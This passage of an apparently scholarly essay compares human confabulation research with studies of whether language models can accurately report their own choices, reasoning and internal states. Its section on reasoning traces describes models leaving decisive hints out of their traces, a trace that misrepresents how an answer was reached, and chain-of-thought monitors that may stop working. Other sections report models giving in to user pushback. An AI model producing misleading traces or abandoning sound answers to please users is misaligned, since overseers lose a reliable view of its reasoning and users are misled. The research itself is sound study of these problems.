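Most answers are not arbitrary picks from a list, and their causes usually existed when the model wrote them. But chance also plays a part whenever the model could easily have answered differently. In Matton and colleagues' nursing example, GPT-3.5 usually chose the woman but sometimes the man, although every run started from the same state. A user who was told to hire the man might ask why the model preferred him. A faithful explanation could mention the qualities that made him a likely choice, but it would also have to say that the model usually chose the woman, and the conversation contains no record of that.

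## Explanations of choices that were secretly swapped

Like Shkolnikov's models, many people will explain a choice they never made, as studies of choice blindness show.

### A card trick with two faces

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the person why they had chosen it.

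On three of these trials, he used a card trick to swap the faces. He had hidden a card showing the other face behind each photograph. He slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve. The participant picked up the face they had rejected and had to explain why they preferred it.

Two participants caught the trick because it was performed clumsily, and the researchers excluded them from the results. The rest noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. People with unlimited time to choose noticed somewhat more, but still no more than 27 percent. Whether the two faces looked alike made no difference.

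The researchers then asked increasingly direct questions, revealed the trick, and let people who now remembered something odd pick out the swapped pictures. Participants caught at most 26 percent of the swaps, including those they identified only afterward. When the researchers described such an experiment to the people who had missed every swap, 84 percent said they would have noticed.

The reasons people gave for the swapped faces closely resembled their reasons for real choices. Raters who did not know which were which found the two sets equally emotional, detailed and confident. Participants were no more likely to be unable to give a reason after a swap. They questioned their own motives more often, but in only 5 percent of cases.

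### What a swap can prove

Unlike the stocking study, a swap can show that a particular person's reason is false. Suppose a man points to a photograph of a blond woman, receives one of a dark-haired woman instead, and says he chose her for her dark hair. The woman he chose was blond, so dark hair can't be why he chose her. Researchers can establish this from the two photographs and a record of where he pointed, without a comparison group or a theory of how the mind makes decisions.

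This works only for reasons that fit only one of the faces. "She has a nice face" could be about either. Johansson and colleagues assigned a reason to one of the faces only when all the raters agreed. Some reasons clearly described the face originally chosen, as when a participant looking at a solemn woman said "I chose her because she smiled". The researchers go too far in calling such reports unquestionably truthful. The woman the participant chose did smile, but the participant may have chosen her for something else.

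The researchers also suggest a more radical reading, in which people might usually confabulate their reasons and only occasionally report the true ones. The similarity between the two sets of reports is weak evidence for this, since a false reason can sound just like a true one. When nobody has swapped the picture, researchers can't tell whether a participant is remembering the choice or just describing the photograph, because the photograph shows the face the participant chose.

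### Did people miss the swaps or keep quiet?

A participant who notices a swap may say nothing, out of politeness or because they assume the mistake was theirs. In that case, giving reasons for the wrong face is closer to playing along than to confabulating.

Later studies give some support to this explanation. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerized version with 32 people in Singapore, participants noticed 16.9 percent of swaps at once, but 75 percent of participants had reported something wrong by the time the researchers had asked a general question about problems with the task. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* found that people detected 18.9 percent of swaps immediately and 60.9 percent at some point. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence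 from measurements of participants' pupils that people can detect swaps without reporting them.

However, politeness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel found that people miss some false feedback even when researchers have told them to look for it.

How often people notice a swap also depends on the material and the participants. People caught 34 percent of swaps between neutral faces but only 18 percent between sad ones, according to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10 percent of adolescents noticed a swap immediately, compared with 51 percent of younger children in an experiment with toys.

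### A guided interview

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether people would notice more swaps if someone first helped them recall the choice. They repeated the face experiment with 30 students. After one of the swaps, the interviewer left the picture face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes asking what the student had looked at first, what happened next, and how they knew they had decided, but never why they had chosen that face. Then the student turned the picture over.

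With the interview, students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80 percent), compared with 16 of 48 (33 percent) without it. They noticed 32 percent immediately with the interview and 10 percent without it. The long delay should have made the task harder. The students evidently remembered the face, but an ordinary "why" question didn't prompt them to use that memory.

Petitmengin and colleagues also conclude that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable. This doesn't follow, because a person can remember a face perfectly and still be wrong about what made them prefer it. Nisbett and Wilson would have counted a memory of the chosen face as content. The students had also just described the face at length, so some may have noticed that the picture did not match their words.

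The study is also weaker because the interviewer knew which pictures had been swapped. The researchers checked that the interviewer's questions revealed nothing about the faces, but an unintended hint in tone or manner is harder to rule out.

### Swapped preferences between texts

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when an experimenter reverses these judgments. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After four of the comparisons, Wu showed them a page with the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their selection, and asked them to justify the choice.

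The workers failed to report 91 percent of the 200 swaps, but Wu's breakdown of the justifications shows that they did not confabulate 91 percent of the time.

| What the justification contained | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong response | 9.0% |
| Details that fit the response the worker had chosen | 34.5% |
| Details that fit the response on the page | 21.0% |
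| General praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

Only the 21 percent are clear cases of a reason that belongs to the wrong response. One worker had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed a worse answer, which said Lucifer was a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and sun. The worker praised this answer as "specific and accurate".

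In the 34.5 percent, workers justified their original choice without mentioning that the page showed a different one. Wu takes this as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler possibility is that some of them didn't reread the page and wrote down what they remembered, in which case their reasons might have been true. Language models did the first round of sorting, and Wu reports a manual check of the results.

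### Telling a model that it chose the other response

Wu also tested 15 language models on 200 pairs of responses. Each model first picked a response and explained its choice. Wu then misstated that choice in the next message. If the model had picked B, Wu began with "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A stronger. Nine of the models accepted the false statement at most 1.5 percent of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33 percent of the time.

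A model that did accept the false statement could completely reverse its assessment. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive" and chose B. When told it had preferred A, it described A as "focused, clear, and relevant". It caught the other 99 false statements in that test.

The models had a much easier task than the people, because their original choice and reasons were still in the context. Wu therefore ran another version in which the models gave only the letter of their choice. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7 percent of the time, up from 1.5 percent. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it, one became less likely, and six still detected it almost every time.

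This suggests that models like DeepSeek-R1 detect the swap by comparing the user's claim with their own earlier text. If they had some inner record of choosing B, they should be able to reject the claim that they chose A whether or not they had written down their reasons. Text matching is much more likely to reveal the swap when the earlier text is a paragraph praising B than when it is a single letter. Wu proposes that the six models that kept noticing the swap reread the two responses, which would not require remembering which one they chose.

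However, the experiment can't rule out that models also use their earlier internal states. When a model writes no explanation, the cache contains no keys and values for one, so Wu changed the text and the internal states together. Wu also removed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace from both versions, so much of the processing behind its choice was unavailable when it read the false statement. An explanation in its first reply may have been the best remaining evidence.

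### Failing to notice and giving in

A model might accept a false statement about its choice just to agree with the user. To study this separately, Wu added a condition in which the user described the choice correctly but disagreed with it, saying that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the 13 models with usable data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent. (Wu left out two models because a coding error had mixed pressure with a false statement.)

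The user had stated the choice correctly, so these models had no false claim to detect. Many of them would correct a user who misreported the model's choice but abandon the same choice when a user criticized it, so a general tendency to agree with the user can't explain the results. Wu also ran a control with the same calm wording but the correct choice, to separate the effect of the false statement from that of the follow-up question.

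Some models may still have detected the false statement and answered as if it were true. A model could treat "What makes A stronger?" as a request to argue for A, just as a person might play along with an experimenter who hands over the wrong photograph.

### A word put in the model's mouth

Lindsey ran an experiment that does separate internal states from text. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the reply himself, using a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models typically called it an accident.

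A model could reach this verdict by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely reply. It could also use the activations from just before the reply, which contain its prediction of what it was about to say. To test which it does, Lindsey injected the concept of bread into those earlier activations and left the text unchanged. The model then became more likely to say that it had meant to write "bread".

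He tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the concept only after the reply, while the model was processing his question, did not have a similar effect. He also checked that the models could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection hadn't just garbled their reading of it. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. These models' judgments about whether they meant to say a word must therefore depend partly on their state before the word appeared.

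"I meant to say that" is then a grounded report, because it changes with the earlier state. It is also false, because Lindsey wrote the word. The models went on to invent explanations for why the word had come to mind. In one of Lindsey's examples, Opus 4.1 gave its explanation confidently. In another, it recognized that its explanation was bizarre and backed away from it.

These results are compatible with Wu's. Wu left the record of the choice intact but misdescribed it, so a model could catch the error by rereading it. Lindsey changed the record, so the model had to rely on either a fresh judgment about the sentence or its earlier prediction. A model may well use whichever evidence is easiest to access. The studies also tested different models, and the only Claude model in Wu's study was the smaller Haiku 4.5.

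Lindsey's design is closer to the card trick, but it uses a single word that the model had no reason to say. To test a real choice, researchers could let a model choose B, change the letter to A in its reply, and ask for its reasons. If the model objected, they could alter its activations from just before the choice and check whether the objection disappeared. This would show whether the model had used its earlier state or had just compared the two responses again.

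### Words changed while the model writes

Lindsey asked the model directly about its own reply. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tested whether models notice interference without being asked. He had 19 open-weight models answer simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", his software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from there. In one condition, the replacement was "Mandela effect", the name for a shared false memory, in case it served as a clue.

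Depending on the model, between 1 and 46 percent of replies mentioned that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1 percent of all replies mentioned that a word had been substituted. Many replies became repetitive or incoherent, or kept returning to the odd word.

Models that did comment usually gave an innocent explanation. After the software inserted "rowboat" into an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B apologized and wrote that it had meant to write "That's all!" Another model attributed "doormat" in its answer about the alphabet to a typo in the user's question. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful. These explanations look like causal theories in Nisbett and Wilson's sense. Odd words in ordinary text usually come from typos or jokes, and rarely from software that changes a sentence while someone is writing it.

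The 0.1 percent figure probably understates what the models could report, because the software changed "the" everywhere, including in any attempt to explain the problem. A model that tried to write that "the" had become "lantern" would have ended up writing that "lantern" had become "lantern", and one reply contained almost exactly that. Changing only the first "the" would be a fairer test.

Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is higher when a model gave a low probability to the word that came next. It rose after the substitutions in all 19 models, and he concludes that every model registers the tampering internally, even when its reply doesn't mention it. But an out-of-place word like "canoe" makes any sentence harder to continue, so the rise shows only that the word disrupted the models' predictions, not that they detected that someone else wrote it. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20B,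 remarked on the odd word in only 13 percent of its replies.

### Answers labeled as the model's own

Accepting an answer as its own can also change how a model judges that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it a second chance to answer, often with advice that supposedly came from another model. They left Gemma's first answer visible in the conversation in some runs and replaced it with "xx" in others.

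Gemma changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5 percent of the time when it was hidden. Seeing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that option by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answer contained no new evidence about the city. The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities Gemma gave to each option.

When the prompt credited the visible earlier answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed its answer about as often as when the earlier one was hidden (33.2 and 31.3 percent). This suggests that Gemma favored the earlier answer because the conversation presented it as its own. The researchers report only changes of answer here, so the comparison doesn't show directly what happened to the model's confidence.

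People show a related effect. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) found that a face people were tricked into accepting can influence their later choices.

Kumaran and colleagues also tried something close to a swapped choice. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and then showed it the wrong answer as its own. Gemma changed that answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when shown its real answer. It was therefore not just copying whatever answer was presented as its own. But it could easily solve the problem again, so the result doesn't show that it remembered its first answer.

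A more revealing test would swap the model's answer to a question it was unsure about. Wu's results suggest that models would be easier to fool on such questions. The models Wu tested accepted more false statements about their choices when they had originally picked the response that human raters rejected, and Wu treats picking that response as a sign of a weak preference.

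## Reports given during a task and reports given afterwards

The people in the choice-blindness studies and the shoppers in the stocking study explained their choices after making them. Psychologists can also ask people to think aloud while they work on a problem. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that such reports can be good evidence of how people think. They thought the errors that Nisbett and Wilson collected came largely from asking people the wrong questions, often too late.

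### What people can say while they work

According to Ericsson and Simon, people can report what is in their short-term memory, which holds the few items (perhaps four) that they are attending to. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head might hold 7 and 45, then a carried 3, then 315, and finally 765, and can say each aloud. Someone who adds 3 and 4 retrieves the answer directly, so no intermediate step enters short-term memory and they have none to report.

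With practice, people also stop attending to the steps of a task, and then they can no longer report them. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes the program run faster but hides its intermediate results.

What people say during a task usually matches what they do. In card-sorting experiments that the psychologists Dulany and O'Connell analyzed, participants stated the rule they were following and then placed a card. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Lucky guesses explain why an earlier study seemed to show that people could sort cards without being able to state the rule. Its participants stated a correct rule on only 48.4 percent of trials and sorted more cards correctly than that, but with only two piles they could often guess right. Allowing for lucky guesses, they had known the right pile on about 43.6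 percent of trials, which is less than the share on which they stated a correct rule.

These results show that people act on the rules they state. But some participants may have followed a rule because they had just announced it, so we can't conclude that the rule was already guiding them before they stated it.

In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) distinguish thinking aloud from explaining oneself to a listener. Participants learn to think aloud by practicing on a problem such as 24 × 36 and saying only what comes to mind, like "carry the 2" or "one forty four". Their speech is fragmentary, and they rarely correct themselves.

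An explanation has to make sense to somebody else, so the speaker fills in abbreviated thoughts and may switch to a more orderly method because it is easier to describe. Students prompted to explain material to themselves understood and remembered it better than a control group. But the researchers then have a record of a different thought process from the one the students would have gone through in silence.

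### What people can say afterwards

Right after a short task, some of what a person attended to is still in short-term memory. Later, the person has to retrieve it from long-term memory, which kept only part of it, and may infer the rest. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who played a wheel-of-fortune game in which patterns signaled whether he would win. He had learned to predict the result, but when the experimenters asked how the winning and losing patterns differed, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that did not fit the patterns.

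The wording of the question matters too. A "yes" to "Did you use a subgoal?" is weak evidence, because a person can say it without remembering anything. If they name a specific subgoal that fits the other evidence, it is much harder to explain how they could have done so without remembering it. Broad questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" can lead people to describe how one *should* do them. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it also described how one should add, although the question was about a particular sum.

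Ericsson and Simon argue that in many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, participants were asked for information they never had. For example, a participant can't remember why she behaved differently from people in another group, because she never compared herself with them. Participants could also answer many of the questions without consulting their memories, which was often easier than trying to remember.

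Research on learning supports this point about questions. People who have learned to pair A with B and B with C are quicker to learn to pair A with C. Early experimenters questioned participants informally afterwards and concluded that the link through B was unconscious, because nobody mentioned it. In 1966, Dean and Martin showed participants each cue again and asked exactly what had come to mind. Most reported using at least one linking word. Participants who had practiced the final list for ten extra rounds reported such links less often, as one would expect if practice removes steps from short-term memory.

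This account risks being circular, because its defenders could explain any false report by saying that the person never attended to the relevant information. They avoid the problem when they can work out in advance what must pass through short-term memory, as with the 315 in 17 × 45. Nobody has a comparable analysis of how people choose stockings or judge a teacher's accent, and Ericsson and Simon admit that the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review provide little data on what participants attended to. The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that people can report intermediate results, and both expect that someone asked "Why did you do that?" some time later may reply with a theory.

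### Whether thinking aloud changes performance

Speaking while solving a problem could change how people solve it, and their reports would then not describe how they solve problems silently. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) discusses a meta-analysis of 94 studies that tested this. On average, performance did not change when people only voiced their current thoughts, but it improved when researchers also asked for something extra, such as an explanation.

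The average does not hold for every task or group. In one study, older adults who thought aloud during Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, gained an average of 11 IQ points. Younger adults did not benefit, and thinking aloud made no difference on three other tasks. The researchers could not explain the gain.

In *The validity of verbal protocols* (1989), Russo, Johnson and Stephens also found exceptions. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem and compared thinking aloud with working in silence. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three three-digit numbers in their heads. It raised accuracy by 20 points when they chose between two gambles, such as a 32 percent chance of $6.90 and a 54 percent chance of $4.30. It did not significantly affect accuracy on anagrams or Raven's matrices, although the anagrams took longer.

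Ericsson and Simon's theory did not predict this pattern. It allowed for trouble with addition, which puts a heavy load on memory, and with Raven's matrices, where people have to translate pictures into words. But it implied that thinking aloud would not affect accuracy on the gambles. Russo and colleagues suggest that students may have tried harder on them because an experimenter was listening. Each of these accuracy figures comes from only six students, so the meta-analysis is a better guide to what usually happens. Thinking aloud may still affect performance in a new task, and Russo and colleagues recommend including a silent group to find out.

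Their study also shows how later reports can go wrong. Some students solved the addition problems silently and described their thoughts immediately afterwards. Those who could see only their answer mentioned an average of 0.6 early steps, compared with 3.6 for students who had thought aloud and 5.2 for those who could see the original problem. The students who saw only their answer seem to have forgotten steps, while those who saw the problem seem to have worked out what they must have done and reported that. These averages come from about three students each, and students who thought aloud may have left out some steps, so this is only suggestive. Still, a model that explains an earlier answer normally has the problem in view too.

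### How far a reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud

A model's reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud, because the model writes it before answering. The model's reply to "How did you get that?" is more like a later report. The model can reread the trace if it is still in the context, as a person might reread their notes. If the software has discarded the trace, the model has to rely on what remains, including any cached keys and values.

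The comparison is imperfect because a trace is part of the process it appears to report. Ericsson and Simon wanted speech that left the thinking unchanged, whereas developers have models write traces because doing so changes the answers, usually for the better. The model reads each step back as it writes the next, so writing a trace is more like working on paper than talking. A trace is therefore more closely tied to the answer than speech needs to be, but it can help produce the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it.

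Training also shapes traces, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways it can make them less informative. Developers may train a model against a monitor that reads its trace, or accidentally let the trace affect the model's grade. Even when they grade only the final output, what the model learns about writing outputs can carry over to its traces, because the same model writes both. The paper itself studies misspecified rewards, which fail to capture what the developers wanted. Human participants come under social pressure too, and experimenters can use warm-up exercises to get them out of the habit of explaining themselves, but no such exercise undoes a model's training.

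Users often do not see the trace itself. *Beyond Training* (2026) checked companies' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text. Anthropic's options included the full text and a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. A summary is a new text written for a reader, so it is more like an explanation than like thinking aloud.

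Much of what a model computes never enters the trace. Barez and colleagues describe a model that writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the correction. On hard competition problems, models have made nonsensical leaps in their traces and still reached the right answer. People leave out steps too, but Ericsson and Simon expected these to be mostly rapid or automatic. Using planted hints, Turpin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that a model can leave out even the thing that decided its answer.

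Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who held that a record of someone thinking aloud is relatively reliable for what it contains, but not for what it omits. The same is true of some models' traces. When a model uses a shortcut without mentioning it, but its written steps still contribute to the answer, Barez and colleagues consider the trace incomplete rather than false. Other traces are unreliable even for what they contain. When Claude worked backwards from a user's suggested answer, its trace misrepresented how it had arrived at a value for the cosine. Barez and colleagues call traces of that kind actively misleading.

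### Testing whether the answer depends on the trace

Researchers can test whether a trace affects a model's answer by altering the trace. Suppose a model correctly writes that the sides of a triangle are 5, 12 and 13, and researchers change the 13 to 16 before letting it continue. If it gives a perimeter of 33, the written number affected its answer. If it still gives 30, it may not have used the written step, or it may have corrected the error without writing the correction. Barez and colleagues cite early work by Lanham and colleagues (2023), who documented correct answers that followed faulty steps.

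A changed answer is easier to interpret, but it shows only that the model can use the altered step, not that the original trace was a true account. A model might use a false number that researchers insert, even though it reached its first answer by another route.

Researchers can avoid inserting anything false by blocking the model's access to part of its own trace. Dalton's experiment with Olmo's written statements about carries, described earlier, did this and suggested that the model was using at least some of what it had written.

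Researchers can check whether the answer was settled in advance by cutting the trace short, or preventing the model from writing one, and making it answer at once. If a model chooses B in 95 of 100 runs without a trace and in 96 of 100 with one, writing the trace probably made little difference. The trace might still be a sound argument for B, like a proof by a mathematician who already knew the theorem was true. But it would be a justification, and a reader who took it as a record of how the model chose B could be wrong.

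Researchers with access to a model's activations can also look there for the answer before the model writes it. Finding it shows that the model had information pointing to that answer, but not that the model was committed to it, because a later step could still have changed the outcome. A better test would combine the two methods: find an early sign of the answer, then alter the trace to see whether the answer changes.

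### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Defenders of traces can reply that these doubts matter less when a model could not do the task without writing a trace. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of successive steps before it produces a word. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model must write down intermediate results and read them back. Readers of the trace can then see at least some of the work. Researchers can identify such tasks by comparing how often the model succeeds with and without a trace.

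This is a good reason to take traces seriously in long calculations or complicated plans, but it does much less to rule out omissions like those in the hint experiments. A model may need many steps to solve a physics problem but very few to copy an answer that a professor suggested, and the task doesn't require it to write the suggestion down. The same is true when a candidate's gender changes a hiring decision. Even when a model needs the text, it may not use the words as a reader would expect.

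A trace can also be useful without being a faithful explanation. Researchers call it monitorable if a reader can use it to predict a property of the model's behavior. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses tests in which a separate model, the monitor, receives the trace without the final answer and has to identify, for instance, whether a hint influenced the response or which theorems the original model applied. A mention of the professor's opinion might be enough for the monitor to detect its influence, even if the trace presents the answer as independently calculated.

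It is uncertain how long traces will remain useful in this way. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites Korbak and colleagues (2025), who argue that developers are lucky to have this tool and that it might not last. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) also reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. As models learn to do more without writing, the argument from necessity will apply to fewer tasks.

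### Asking about an altered computation

People start to lose the contents of short-term memory within seconds, but a model's cached keys and values don't fade while the software keeps them. For a model, a question asked late therefore differs from one asked early mainly in how much text has come in between and what the software has discarded.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, designed a test that varies when a model reports on its own computation. Software alters the model's activations while it processes an ordinary benchmark question, and the model is then asked whether its computation has changed. In matched control runs, the software changes nothing. The model is asked either before it has written anything or after it has completed the task. In the later version, its answer to the benchmark question may be visible or hidden, to separate any memory of the change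 from clues in the text.

Only part of this design has produced usable results. The "delayed" version hid the task and the model's answer but had no real delay. The version with the answer in view had only a trial run of 22 pairs that mixed several conditions, and the model never reported a change, whether or not there had been one. So the study doesn't yet show whether models report an altered computation better during a task or afterwards.

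The models did badly in the conditions that Ferrara tested. Eight open models, with up to 15 billion parameters, had to distinguish altered runs from control runs. On a scale where guessing scores 0, their combined score was 0.00 when the question came immediately. In separate tests of three of the models, the score was 0.017 when the question came immediately and 0.026 when the task and answer were hidden. In the largest set of tests, with 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, their reports ranked the altered run above the control 50.07 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

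Some models gave nearly the same answer every time. Qwen2.5-7B's answer was always that nothing had changed, while Mistral-7B's was nearly always that something had. A test that used only altered runs could have made Mistral look very good at detecting changes.

The activations did contain evidence of the alteration. A simple classifier using them distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8 percent accuracy for Qwen and 75 percent for Mistral. In later layers, it made no errors on 48 test examples from either model. Qwen's stated confidence was also lower after an alteration, averaging 0.62 compared with 0.86 without one, even though it answered "no" in both cases. Ferrara picked out this result as the largest of eight without correcting for the number of comparisons, so it needs replication.

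Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the report. That is plausible, but a classifier may be able to extract information that the model's later layers cannot use. The prompt may also have mattered. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' Qwen model almost always denied an injection until they added a document explaining how it could detect one. Ferrara's alterations were also harder to describe than theirs. A model could name an injected concept such as "bread", but it may have no word for the effect of silencing or rescaling a set of activations.

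## Whether speakers explain themselves better than observers can

People can explain their own behavior accurately without drawing on self-knowledge. If a woman says she took a job for the salary, she is probably right, but her neighbor might have given the same reason, knowing only what people usually want from a job. To find out whether speakers know more than that, researchers can give an observer the same outside evidence and ask the observer to explain the speaker's behavior. If the observer is equally accurate, the speaker's accuracy doesn't require privileged access.

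If an observer explains the speaker's behavior as well as the speaker does, that doesn't prove the speaker was guessing, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. If the speaker does better, they must have had extra information, but that could be a memory of similar choices rather than access to the process behind this one. For the comparison to be fair, the observer must be as capable as the speaker and try as hard.

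Nisbett and Wilson ran a version of this test when they compared participants with outsiders, but only in situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results provide little evidence about more ordinary choices.

### Choosing homes and movies

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compared choosers with observers in five online studies of 1,144 people in the United States.

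In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two of these studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real movies, rated for qualities such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one movie they had chosen. Participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

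Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had influenced their choices. They also said whether they had used each of three shortcuts: going by a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about, and noting only which option was better on an attribute, not by how much. Morris and colleagues compared these reports with the weights and shortcuts that best fitted the 100 choices.

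The average correlation (1 is a perfect match) between a participant's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 in the movie study. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, so they only had to name it to get a perfect score. Without such participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

People were worse at describing how they had turned the attributes into a choice. Only 35 and 36 percent of participants in the home studies, and 47 percent in the movie study, correctly said which shortcuts they had and hadn't used. Guessing would have been right about 17 percent of the time.

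Most specialists underestimated how accurate the stated weights would be. After reading a description of the home studies, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32. The experts' average prediction for the shortcuts, however, was 36 percent, which was almost exactly right.

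For the last two studies, the researchers recruited observers. Each observer saw all the choices of one earlier participant and tried to work out that person's weights and shortcuts. Observers earned more money if they were more accurate, while choosers did not. Even so, the observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers'. Choosers were also 24 to 35 percent more likely than observers to get all the shortcuts right.

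The observers had the full record of choices and the same general knowledge of what people want from a home, so the choosers must have drawn on something else, though not necessarily introspection. Someone who lives in Manhattan, for instance, might infer that they are unusually willing to give up space for a good location. If choosers relied on theories like this, observers from similar backgrounds should have done better than other observers, and choosers with more experience of renting homes or picking movies should have been more accurate. Neither was the case, although some choosers may have had theories about themselves unrelated to background or experience.

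### How far this challenges the 1977 thesis

If people could explain their choices only by applying general theories, they should explain them no better than observers who have the same theories and a complete record of the choices. Morris and colleagues also identify a flaw in studies from the 1970s and 1980s that tested whether people know how much weight they give each attribute of an option. Those studies assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds up the results, but only 40 percent of Morris and colleagues' participants chose that way, so the older studies probably misjudged what people knew.

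Nisbett and Wilson would have a partial reply, because they accepted that people privately know their intentions and what they attend to. Someone who decides early on to choose whichever home has less traffic can remember that decision and report it. Participants had good reason to settle on a rule, since they had to make 100 similar choices and were told to watch how they chose. But people who weighed several attributes were also fairly accurate, and their accuracy is harder to explain as just remembering a rule.

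The studies don't address the best-known cases of confabulation. Every attribute was labeled in a table, whereas the shoppers in the stocking study had no label indicating that position might matter. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the two homes but did not ask participants whether the order had affected them. Someone could have reported all nine weights perfectly without realizing that they also favored whichever home was on the right.

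Real choices seldom come with a table of attributes, and Morris and colleagues suggest that people may find attributes harder to report when nobody has spelled them out. People may also be less accurate about social choices, such as hiring, where they have a motive to overlook or hide a bias. Morris and colleagues propose connecting their work with the older experiments by adding subtle visual cues that change how people choose, then checking whether people can report the change.

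Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured predicted it, including how much insight people said they had into themselves, so a listener has no obvious way to tell which speakers are accurate.

### Guessing a temperature setting

Plunkett and colleagues have since adapted this design for language models, but other researchers have used simpler questions. One is whether a model can correctly report its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of each word is. A higher temperature produces more surprising text.

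Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini models to judge whether their temperature was high or low. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. They count a correct answer as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature affects the text, which the model can then use to estimate the temperature.

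Comșa and Shanahan did not extend this to Gemini's account of how it had written a poem about elephants. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They think it was probably imitating the way human writers describe their work.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too generous. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. If she correctly says she has a fever, her temperature helped cause her report, but she has only read a thermometer. They propose a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

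They then tested two GPT and two Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when asked for a "factual" one, whatever the real setting was. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models' temperatures, and neither kind of judgment was more accurate than guessing. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) also interprets these results as a sign that the reports rest on surface cues that anyone could use.

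The critics have the better argument, although they could not test the original Gemini models, which were no longer available. A report that depends only on the visible text also fails Lindsey's criterion of internality. But a model could in principle do better than an outsider. It could compare each word the software picked with its own predictions, and a run of words it had rated unlikely would suggest a high temperature. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" suggests that some Claude models can make such a comparison for a single word. The models Song and colleagues tested showed no sign of using this method.

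### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found stronger evidence of privileged access by training models to predict their own behavior. For instance, they asked a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it completed the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The model had to reply without writing out the completion first.

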